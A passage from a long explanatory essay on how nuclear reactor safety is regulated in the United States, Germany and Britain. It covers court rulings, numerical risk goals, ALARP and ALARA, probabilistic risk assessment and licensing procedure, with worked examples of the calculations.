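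The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published the final version of its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* in 1971, after it had already issued construction permits for dozens of reactors. The 55 criteria cover matters such as fire protection, emergency cooling and containment. They set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those that already had permits, but were only guidance for any other type, including a breeder like Fermi 1. The AEC conceded that the criteria were "not yet complete". It had not settled, for example, what kinds of pipe break a plant must withstand, or how to prevent a single cause from disabling several backup systems at once.

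The criteria were therefore based on licensing experience, whereas most boiler rules had been responses to explosions. The AEC's staff learned which questions to ask by reviewing one plant after another, and the criteria recorded what they had learned. This made the criteria practical, but it also meant that anything the AEC had already approved was unlikely to fail them. In 1992 the NRC decided not to apply the criteria to plants whose construction permits were issued before 21 May 1971, the date the criteria took effect. The decision grandfathered these older plants, though each had been reviewed individually.

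### The German answer

West Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant had taken the precautions against damage that were necessary according to "the state of science and technology". This is the most demanding of three formulas in German law. The "generally recognised rules of technology" require only what most practitioners accept. The "state of technology" requires the most advanced methods that engineers have shown to work. The "state of science and technology" requires whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge calls for, and the authority must refuse the licence if those precautions are not yet technically possible.

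A farmer living near Kalkar, on the lower Rhine, sued to stop construction of a 300-megawatt fast breeder reactor. The administrative appeals court in Münster doubted whether parliament could leave so much to officials, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court in 1977.

The Constitutional Court upheld the clause in August 1978. Under the German constitution, parliament must take the essential decisions itself where basic rights are at stake. The court held that parliament had done so by deciding to permit nuclear power and by making the protection of life and health a purpose of the Act, and that it did not have to write the technical requirements into the statute. The court reasoned that a fixed rule would fall behind as knowledge grew, leaving people near a reactor less protected than they would be under a clause that obliged officials to keep up. It called this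 the dynamic protection of basic rights. The court thus treated the pace of change as a reason to require more of the applicant, whereas Brennan had treated it as a reason to give the AEC more discretion.

The court also had to decide how much danger could remain. It reasoned that a law requiring absolute safety would prevent the state from licensing almost any technology, because knowledge drawn from experience can always turn out to be wrong. It settled for a standard it called practical reason, under which officials may grant a licence if, by the best current knowledge, serious damage is practically excluded. "Residual risk" is the possibility of harm that remains beyond that point because human knowledge is limited. The court did not quantify this risk, but held that all citizens must put up with it.

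One weakness of this idea is that the experts who judge whether damage is practically excluded may have incomplete knowledge. A fault that none of them has thought of counts as residual risk, however likely it is. The loose plate at Fermi 1 would have counted as residual risk before it moved.

The Federal Administrative Court dealt with part of this problem in December 1985, in a case about a reactor planned at Wyhl, near Freiburg. A lower court had blocked the plant in 1977 because the design had no concrete shield in case the reactor vessel burst. The federal court upheld the licence and added to the law in two ways. First, officials must consider not only proven dangers but also harm that science can neither confirm nor rule out, and must take account of every tenable scientific view, not just the prevailing one. Second, the licensing authority is responsible for assessing the risk. A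 court checks whether the authority investigated thoroughly and made cautious enough assumptions, but does not substitute its own assessment. Technical guidelines that the government has adopted through a proper expert process can also bind the courts, within the limits of the statute.

The Wyhl reactor was never built. The Kalkar breeder was essentially complete by the mid-1980s, but the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the remaining permits, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991, after about 7 billion marks had been spent on it. So the momentum Douglas described can be overcome even after that much spending, although the state government had turned against the breeder on political as well as technical grounds.

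### Fixed rules and open criteria

The main objection to an open criterion, as Kalkar illustrates, is the discretion it gives officials. They can use it to approve a reactor despite their advisers' doubts, as the AEC did in 1956, or to hold up a finished plant they dislike. With fixed rules, a company knows what it has to build before it spends the money, similar plants get similar treatment, and voters can see what their representatives have decided. The extra cost of redoing work halfway through construction at American plants suggests how much predictability can be worth.

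Fixed rules go out of date sooner than flexible ones, and statutes are the slowest rules to change. A paper in the International Atomic Energy Agency's collection *Licensing and Regulatory Control of Nuclear Installations* (1975) recommends that parliament set the principles and the licensing authority write the technical rules, so that the authority can revise them as knowledge develops without going back to parliament each time. The United States arrived at roughly this arrangement in 1971, and Germany did so through its technical guidelines.

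Agency rules provide less democratic control than one might expect. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* points out that they bind people who live near a proposed plant and may never have heard that the agency was writing them. Those people can rarely challenge the rules at a later hearing. The NRC could also remove a question from the hearing by classing it as "generic", meaning common to all plants of a type. By 1979 it had considered more than a hundred such issues and labelled 17 of them unresolved safety issues. It kept licensing plants in the meantime, as long as its staff could give a plausible reason to expect a solution. Publishing the design criteria had made American licensing more predictable, but the NRC still put off hard questions.

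An open criterion seems better for the first few machines of a kind, when a detailed rule would be based mostly on guesses. The case for a detailed rule grows stronger as similar plants multiply, because reviewers know more and unequal treatment affects more people. The United States adopted detailed rules late, after issuing dozens of permits.

### What had to exist before a reactor could run

Both countries required the statute to contain a safety criterion, however broad, before a reactor could operate. The state also needed competent people to apply it, and the Fermi dispute led Congress to strengthen that part of the system. In 1957 Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a permanent statutory body, required its reports on licence applications to be public, and made hearings compulsory. In 1974 it split up the AEC so that the body that licensed reactors no longer had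 to promote them.

The authority also had to make a finding and give reasons that a court could examine. German judges enforced this requirement strictly in the case of the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear plant. The builders had moved the reactor building about 70 metres because of the earthquake risk, and the authority had not properly reassessed the safety of the changed design before it issued the first permit. In September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court declared that permit unlawful. The plant, which had cost billions of marks and had been running for about a year, shut down and never restarted.

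## How an acceptable level of risk is set

American law required "adequate protection" and the German court accepted a "residual risk", but neither expressed the acceptable risk as a number. Engineers were the first to do so. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging a reactor by how often each possible accident would happen and how much radioactivity it would release. He measured the release in curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland.

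### Farmer's curve

American reviewers had relied on the "maximum credible accident", which required a plant to withstand credible accidents and let designers ignore the rest. Farmer saw no sharp boundary between credible accidents and the rest. He drew a graph of the frequency of a release against its size, both on logarithmic scales, with a line sloping down across it. The designer plots each accident as a point. Any accident above the line happens too often for its size, so the designer must make it rarer or smaller.

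The slope of the line expresses an attitude to large accidents. Somebody who minds one release of 10,000 curies exactly as much as ten releases of 1,000 would set the permitted frequency f for a release of size C by

f × C = constant

which gives a slope of −1. Farmer's line was steeper, at about −1.5, so an accident ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare.

A line of this kind limits each accident separately, so a plant with a hundred possible accidents just under the line passes, even though it is far more dangerous than a plant with only one. Curies are also a poor guide to harm, which depends on the wind and on who lives nearby. The American goals that followed limited the total risk and expressed it in deaths.

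### The American goals of 1986

NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes nearly twenty years of proposals. In 1973 the AEC's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. After Three Mile Island, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drew up trial limits, some of them based on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant kills an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the committee proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than 2. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed that the most exposed neighbour should face a yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, proposed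 an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, arguing that people already accept that much risk in everyday life.

The NRC adopted its final policy in August 1986. It started from two broad aims: a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. To measure success, the NRC took one-tenth of 1% of the risks people already face. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The arithmetic is then

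prompt death: 0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

death from cancer: 0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2 in a million a year

The limit on prompt death applies to the average person within a mile of the site boundary, and the limit on cancer applies to the population within ten miles.

The NRC did not derive the 0.1% figure from a calculation. Many industry commenters had preferred 1%. The NRC explained that 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern, and added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant.

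The goals leave out much of what people fear from a reactor. They limit the risk to each person, so the number of people living nearby matters very little. A plant at the cancer limit would cause an average of 0.02 deaths a year if 10,000 people lived within ten miles and 2 if a million did, and it would meet the goal in both cases. The NRC also debated whether to count contaminated land and damaged property, but set no goal for either. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan drove about 150,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed nobody promptly, so it would barely count towards the first limit.

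### From deaths to damaged cores

To compare a plant directly with these goals, an analyst has to model the weather, the evacuation and the dose to each neighbour. The NRC's staff usually stop the analysis earlier and use two working limits. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, less than once in 100,000. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes such limits as surrogates for the goals when applied to light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled kind.

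The link to the health goals is a multiplication. In a study of severe accidents at the Surry plant in Virginia, a large early release had roughly a 3 in 100 chance of killing a given person close to the plant. At the working limit, that person's yearly risk is

1/100,000 × 3/100 = 3 in 10 million

which is under the goal of 5 in 10 million. For cancer, the chance was about 4 in 1,000 after core damage with the containment open:

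1/10,000 × 4/1,000 = 4 in 10 million

which is a fifth of the goal.

The limit on core damage came before the health goals, though the working limits can look like consequences of them. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 a year for a large-scale fuel melt. It added a separate limit on large releases after a melt, because the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and several failures at once would make it hard to show with great confidence that melts were much rarer than the goal. The NRC left the core damage figure out of the 1986 policy and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

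Later research has further weakened the link between the limit for large early releases and the health goal. EPRI cites a newer NRC study in which the worst expected release from one plant gave a neighbour a 1.5 in a million chance of early death, instead of 3 in 100. With that figure, a plant exactly at the limit would be about 33,000 times safer than the health goal requires. An operator could cite this as a reason to relax the working limits. The argument for keeping them is that they also protect against evacuation and the loss of land, which the health goals do not cover.

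The NRC gave up on a third number, the 1986 policy's suggestion that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years of operation. The policy did not define "large release". The staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any version would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the NRC let them stop.

The NRC uses the goals to judge its regulations as a whole. In 1990 it decided that calculated risks were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and it continued to make a separate finding of adequate protection for each plant.

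### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published the levels of risk it considered tolerable in 1988, after the inspector who held the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor asked it to explain what they were. The HSE defined a tolerable risk as one that people will live with for the sake of a benefit, as long as somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where possible.

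The framework has two boundaries. An activity is normally unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if the yearly risk of death is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The figure for workers roughly matched the risk in the most dangerous trades of the time, and the HSE set the public's limit ten times lower. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors do not usually press for further reductions. Between the two boundaries, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

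The test for ALARP comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Inspectors apply this test by multiplying the benefit of a precaution by a "disproportion factor". At the Sizewell inquiry, the HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for the public where the risk was low, and 10 for the public where it was high.

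Suppose that 50 people live beside a plant and each has a 5 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. A filter would cut this to 1 in 100,000 for the plant's remaining 40 years. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

50 × 4/100,000 × 40 = 0.08

If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the filter's benefit is £160,000 (leaving aside any discount for deaths far in the future). The filter costs £500,000, about 3.1 times the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, and so would an inspector who required spending only up to a factor of 2 times the benefit. An inspector who used a factor of 10 would require the filter, because the operator would have to spend up to £1.6 million. The residents' risk is half the public limit, which is hard to call either low or high, so the decision depends on which factor the inspector thinks appropriate.

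The American cancer goal is 50 times stricter than the British limit for the public, but it is only a target for plants in general, whereas a British operator may not exceed the limit and must keep reducing the risk below it. The NRC's 1982 draft would also have required the risk to society to be as low as reasonably achievable, but the NRC removed that phrase the next year.

### Calculating a risk nobody has observed

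The American core damage limit allows an average of one damaged core per century among a hundred reactors, which is too rare to verify by observation. Analysts instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the frequency of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts.

Analysts start with an event that disrupts a nuclear plant, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system either works or fails. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to pumps, valves, switches and human mistakes that have known failure rates. In an NRC study that uses the Surry nuclear plant as its example, one of the more likely accidents is a station blackout, the loss of both outside power and the backup generators.

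With round numbers invented for illustration, suppose that the grid fails once in 20 years, that each of two diesel generators fails to start 1 time in 50, and that a steam-driven pump, the last means of cooling the core, fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, the core is damaged with a yearly frequency of

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 2 in a million

If 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 730. The frequency of core damage then more than triples, to about 7 in a million. A failure of this kind occurred at Browns Ferry, where one cable fire disabled many safety systems together.

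The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all accident sequences that damage the reactor core. To compare a plant's risk with the health goals, analysts multiply this frequency by the chance that the containment fails, then model where the radioactivity would go and how many people it would kill.

Some of the variation in the results reflects real differences between plants. NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, part of a study of five plants, found significant differences in core damage frequency and traced them to design and operation. Other differences seem to come from the analysts. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a long-standing critic of the NRC, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The owner first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah, then recalculated and found it only twice as likely.

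### WASH-1400 and the accident record

The first full assessment was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually known as WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

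Critics of WASH-1400 attacked its failure data, its treatment of common causes and the confident tone of its summary. The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But it also found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and it could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so the accident supported its method more than its reassuring summary.

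The world's commercial power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years. Five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one damaged reactor for every 4,000 years of operation. Fukushima should probably count as one accident, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, and the rate is then one accident for every 6,700 years.

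Whether this refutes the calculations depends on the figure under test. If the true frequency gives an expected number of accidents m, the chance of seeing three or more is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

At 1 in 10,000, m is 2 and the chance is about 32%, so the record is compatible with the NRC's working limit. At the WASH-1400 figure of 1 in 20,000, m is 1 and the chance falls to 8%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.1%, so the world's reactors have almost certainly not been that safe on average.

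The comparison is rough because Chernobyl was a Soviet design without Western-style containment, and WASH-1400 dealt only with American plants, which have had one such accident in about 5,000 years of combined operation. The count also leaves out partial melts such as the one at Fermi 1. The comparison still gives a reason to distrust very small calculated frequencies, because an assessment covers only the accidents its analysts thought of. The advisory committee told the NRC in 1987 that incomplete analysis was inevitable, and that the methods of the time dealt mainly with a plant's design and hardly at all with how well people ran it.

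### The benzene case

When the evidence is this uncertain, it matters who has to estimate the risk. An applicant for a reactor licence must show that the plant is safe enough. For hazards in American workplaces, the regulator must show that the risk is too high, because of a court case about benzene, a solvent and component of petrol that causes leukaemia.

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody had found a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so the law required the lowest level industry could feasibly achieve. It did not estimate how many deaths the change would prevent. The Supreme Court struck down the standard in 1980 by 5 to 4. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Before OSHA could set a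 standard, it had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk and that the new one would reduce it.

Stevens said, for example, that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from chlorinated water is plainly not significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He added that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the majority had invented a requirement Congress never wrote, and that workers would bear the consequences while the science remained uncertain.

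OSHA then did the calculation. It estimated that 95 of every 1,000 workers exposed to 10 parts per million throughout their careers would die of leukaemia as a result, compared with 10 at 1 part per million. In 1987 it again set the limit at 1 part per million. The ruling led to a better-supported standard, but workers waited nine years for the same limit.

OSHA has since used Stevens's 1 in 1,000 as a guide to acceptable risk over a whole career. The British limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, would come to about 45 in 1,000 over a 45-year career. The risk at the new benzene limit is still well above 1 in 1,000, because the law requires only what is feasible.

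### Whether any dose of radiation is safe

Radiation protection uses an assumption similar to OSHA's about benzene. Under the linear no-threshold model, the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. The evidence for this is strong at high doses, but at low doses researchers find it much harder to distinguish cancers caused by radiation from other cancers (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The last step of a risk assessment uses this model to estimate deaths from doses.

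The model also supports the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even within the legal limits. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and the rule (Executive Order 14300). The NRC kept the model. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC concluded that science does not currently support a threshold below which radiation is categorically safe. But in July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA and require specific protective measures that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit.

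The basic dose limits would stay the same, but the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the limit on radioactive releases from plants would rise. The text of the NRC proposal would also let some workers exceed an annual limit if they stayed within a multi-year limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". He expected little change at existing plants but faster progress for companies designing small reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposes the change in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, partly because the NRC has reaffirmed the science on which ALARA rests.

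The arithmetic gives that objection some force. A common estimate under the linear model is 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 people who each receive one rem, a unit of dose. The yearly limit for a member of the public is 0.1 rem, so somebody at the limit takes on a risk of

0.1 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 100,000

for each year of exposure, which is 25 times the 1986 cancer goal. Under ALARA, the NRC's design guide for emissions from water-cooled reactors has been 0.005 rem a year. That gives a risk of 2.5 in a million, close to the goal. ALARA has therefore been doing much of the work that the dose limit appears to do.

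The NRC can accept the linear model and still decide that further dose reductions are not worth requiring. That is a judgment about tolerable risk, which the science of low doses cannot settle. The NRC expects industry practice and the remaining rules to keep doses down. The Department of Energy went further in January 2026, dropping ALARA without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July, the NRC expected to finish its rule within months, and public comment on the proposal closed on 31 August.

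### Who should choose the number

In Britain, the dispute is about ALARP itself. In November 2025, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported that regulation had become too conservative and too concerned with process. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommends that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. A judge in the country's highest court had already criticised the gross disproportion test in 2011, calling it "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute (Nail, 2025).

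In March 2026, the UK government accepted all 47 of the nuclear taskforce's recommendations. It promised to keep safety standards in line with international norms while applying them proportionately, "including in relation to cost", and planned an expert panel on how the nuclear industry and its regulators interpret the tolerability framework. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the panel's deadline is June 2026 and the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses British reactors, is working with the government on a plan to have new methods fully in place by mid-2027, according to its *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026).

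There is a good argument for letting elected politicians set the acceptable level of risk. Engineers can estimate a risk, but how much of it to impose on people who live near a plant is a political question. The NRC's own history calls setting safety criteria "predominantly social and political". The danger is that the ministers who set the level also want the plants built. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) asks how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence, and the AEC's experience as both promoter and regulator suggests that the worry is reasonable.

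Defining gross disproportion would at least make decisions more predictable. If the law set the factor at 3, the operator in the earlier example could refuse to fit the £500,000 filter, and the residents would know that Parliament had chosen that factor.

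## How a reactor licence turns a safety goal into conditions

To run a reactor, an operator needs more specific requirements than "adequate protection" or a limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. These requirements include how much water the emergency pumps must deliver and how long the plant may keep running when one of those pumps breaks down. In the United States, the applicant does most of the work of deriving them from these goals, and the NRC's staff check it. The results then become conditions of the licence.

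### One plant, from application to licence

Indian Point 2, a water-cooled reactor on the Hudson River about 24 miles north of New York City, went through the two-step licensing procedure that the NRC still offers under Part 50 of its regulations. The utility, Consolidated Edison, applied for a construction permit in December 1965.

The main document in such an application is the preliminary safety analysis report. It describes the site and the design, lists the accidents the applicant has analysed, and gives the amount of radiation calculated to escape in each. The applicant can leave design details for later if it identifies the safety features that still need research and has a programme that should settle the open questions before construction ends. The Supreme Court approved this practice in the Fermi 1 case.

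The staff question the applicant, usually for many months, and publish a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards then gives its opinion in a public letter. In its August 1966 letter on Indian Point 2, the committee pressed for stronger emergency cooling. A licensing board, typically a lawyer and two technical experts, then holds a hearing. The law requires a hearing for every construction permit, even if nobody objects. Neighbours can take part if they have a recognised interest in the case and raise a specific dispute, known as a contention. The AEC issued the Indian Point 2 permit in October 1966, ten months after the application.

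Consolidated Edison filed a final safety analysis report in 1968, with the plant half built, and the staff and the committee reviewed the design again. A hearing is held at this second stage only if someone requests it, and local and environmental groups did. The hearing opened in December 1970 and continued into 1973. The AEC granted the full operating licence in September 1973, after finding that the plant matched its application and that there was reasonable assurance it could run safely.

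An operating licence comes with technical specifications, which set out what the operators may and may not do. Some set limits on temperature and pressure, or the point at which the reactor must shut down automatically. Others list the equipment that must be ready for use. The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse plants require both trains (duplicate sets) of emergency cooling equipment to be ready while the reactor is at power. If one train breaks down, the operators have 72 hours to repair it. If they can't, they have six more hours to shut the reactor down.

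The specifications also turn the statute's broad goal into regular tests, many of which are based on assumptions in the safety analysis. If the analysis assumes that a diesel generator will supply power within ten seconds of a blackout, technicians must periodically start the generator and time it.

### Deciding before construction

Under the two-step procedure, the main safety finding comes only after the money is spent. Utilities disliked this because they could finish a plant and then fail to get a licence. Justice Douglas had feared that the agency would feel obliged to approve whatever the company had built. In 1989 the NRC added a second route, Part 52, which addresses both concerns by moving the main safety finding ahead of construction.

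Under Part 52 the applicant submits an essentially complete design, often one that the NRC has already certified for use at any suitable site. The staff review, the committee's letter and the main hearing all take place before the reactor is built. The NRC then issues a combined licence to build and operate the plant. The licence includes a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum flow for a particular pump.

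Vogtle 3 in Georgia received its combined licence in February 2012 and was the first American reactor to go into operation under one. In August 2022 the NRC found that the plant had met its acceptance criteria, by then 398 of them, and let the owner load fuel. At that point opponents could no longer contest whether the criteria were good enough. They could have obtained a hearing only by showing that the plant had missed, or would miss, a particular criterion, and that this would affect safety.

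As the earlier example showed, an official who weighs costs against benefits will accept more risk in a finished plant than in a planned one. Part 52 puts the main decision before construction, when such an official would be stricter. This requires everyone to know more in advance, so the procedure suits a familiar design better than a first attempt. It also makes changes awkward. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC thinks some of the changes that needed its approval during Vogtle's construction "may not have been important to safety".

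### The accidents a plant must withstand

Much of a safety analysis report concerns design-basis accidents, which a plant must be able to withstand without a harmful release. For a water-cooled reactor, the most demanding is usually a clean break in the largest cooling pipe. The analyst assumes that the break happens at full power and that the outside electricity supply also fails.

Under the single-failure rule, the analyst must then assume that one more safety component fails, whichever would make matters worst. If the reactor needs one emergency pump, the designer therefore has to provide two. If a single event, such as a fault in a shared power supply, would disable several components, the rule counts their loss as one failure.

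The rule is simple to check because it depends only on the number of failures, not on how likely they are. Suppose that each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed and that failures are independent. Two full-size pumps will both fail 1 time in 10,000. If the reactor instead has three half-size pumps and needs two of them, it will be short of water about 3 times in 10,000. Both designs meet the rule. A pair of full-size pumps that each failed 1 time in 10 would also meet it, although both would fail 1 time in 100. Probabilistic risk assessment shows the difference, which is one reason the NRC came to use both methods.

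The single-failure rule is based on a broader principle called defence in depth. Designers put several barriers between the fuel and the public, including the metal tube around the fuel, the steel vessel and the containment building, and add an emergency plan in case they all fail. This is meant to limit the damage from mistakes in the analysis, since even an accident that nobody foresaw has to get through every barrier. The barriers give less protection if one event can defeat several of them at once, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding more.

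All of this depends on the list of accidents, which regulators have had to extend. In the 1980s, the NRC added rules on two missing cases, a complete loss of alternating-current power and a disturbance in which the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction. In its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC concedes that the regulations use "design basis events" to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment but have no general criteria for choosing those events. Reviewers have relied on a list in a staff manual, drawn up for large water-cooled reactors.

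### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Just after shutdown, the heat is about 6% of full power, or roughly 165 megawatts at Indian Point 2. If a large pipe breaks, most of the cooling water boils off or escapes in less than a minute, and the emergency system must refill the vessel before the fuel overheats.

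The fuel sits inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy, known as cladding. Hot zirconium reacts with steam:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up. It also produces hydrogen, which can explode, and makes the metal cladding tubes brittle. When cold water reaches them, they may shatter into rubble that is hard to cool.

In the early 1960s, reviewers could treat the containment as a backup in case the cooling system failed. Reactors then grew so large that a melted core might burn through the containment floor. Consolidated Edison's first design for Indian Point 2 included a water-cooled tank beneath the vessel to catch melted fuel, but the company dropped the tank after strengthening the emergency cooling. In 1967, an AEC task force similarly focused on preventing meltdowns because nobody could guarantee that one would be contained. The containment now depended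 on emergency cooling that had never been tested in a real accident.

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho ran small-scale trials with an electrically heated core. Steam rushing towards the break carried out most of the emergency cooling water, and very little reached the core. Reactor makers objected that the rig had only one cooling loop and was too small to represent a power plant. This was a fair objection to using the tests to predict how a plant would behave. But the AEC's computer models had failed to predict the test results, and two of its own reviewers advised that such calculations were not a sound enough basis for licensing.

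The AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971 without prior public comment, and they took effect at once. An applicant had to show by calculation that after the worst pipe break the cladding would stay below 2,300°F and no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam. Opponents of nuclear plants, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, attacked the criteria in one licensing hearing after another. To stop the same argument from delaying every plant, the AEC moved it into a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972.

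Officials had expected the hearing to take weeks. It took 125 days over about a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Under cross-examination, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted the models. Manufacturers argued the criteria were already too strict. More than a dozen reactors, including Indian Point 2, received operating licences under the interim criteria while the hearing or the decision was pending.

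The commissioners announced the final criteria on 28 December 1973. The calculated cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200°F. Oxidation may not go through more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, because metal that stays hot long enough turns brittle even below the temperature limit. The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

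An appendix to the rule specified how to do the calculation, and it probably mattered as much as the limits. Analysts had to assume 20% more decay heat than the accepted standard gave, so the figure for Indian Point 2 rose from 165 megawatts to nearly 200. The extra margin might cover errors in the models. In 1988 the NRC allowed more realistic calculations, provided the analyst also estimated their uncertainty.

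Better evidence became available only after the plants were running. In December 1978 and May 1979, engineers in Idaho simulated large pipe breaks in a small nuclear reactor built for the purpose. Emergency water reached the core, and the cladding temperature peaked below about 1,200°F. The AEC had assumed correctly that emergency cooling would work after a large break, but it had licensed plants for years without knowing this.

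The accident at Three Mile Island fell between those two tests. A small leak drained the cooling system, and operators who misread their instruments throttled back the emergency pumps. Nearly half of the cladding reacted. For a core with 20 tonnes of zirconium, the 1% limit allows about

0.01 × 20,000 × 4/91 = 9 kilograms of hydrogen

and Three Mile Island produced several hundred. The 22,000 pages had dealt mostly with whether the equipment could cope with a large break, which is a different question from whether people would leave it running in a small one.

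According to the NRC, tests at Argonne National Laboratory, published in 2008, showed that hydrogen absorbed by the cladding during normal use makes it turn brittle sooner in an accident, so the oxidation limit may not always keep the metal ductile. The limit is still in force, but the July 2026 proposal would add an alternative rule that requires designers to address these effects directly. The 2,200°F limit would stay in the existing rule, but under the alternative it would appear only in guidance, as one acceptable value.

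### When a new rule binds an old plant

The cooling criteria of 1973 applied to both new reactors and those already in service. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed so many further changes on existing plants that utilities asked for protection, and in 1985 the NRC tightened its backfit rule. Backfitting means making a licensee change a plant, or how it runs the plant, because the regulator's requirements have changed since approval.

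The NRC can order a backfit (a change to an already approved plant) if it would substantially increase the protection of the public and the benefit justifies the cost. The NRC does not have to weigh the cost if the change is necessary for adequate protection or to make the plant comply with rules it should already meet. The 1987 court ruling on cost concerned an earlier version of this backfit rule, which the NRC rewrote in 1988.

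Suppose that a new valve would cut the chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 a year at a plant with 20 years left to run, and that an accident would give the surrounding population a total dose of 2 million person-rem (one person-rem is one rem received by one person). The expected saving is

1/100,000 × 20 × 2,000,000 = 400 person-rem

The NRC has valued a person-rem at $5,200 in recent years, which makes the valve worth about $2.1 million, excluding property damage. If the valve costs $5 million, the NRC cannot require it as an ordinary improvement, but the owner must install it regardless of cost if the commissioners decide that adequate protection requires it.

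Owners have a reasonable case for the rule, since they invested in reliance on a licence and each new requirement can cost millions. But a new requirement rarely passes the test at a plant with a short remaining life, because it has fewer years to produce a benefit. The oldest plants therefore tend to keep the oldest standards, even without a formal exemption.

### Fukushima

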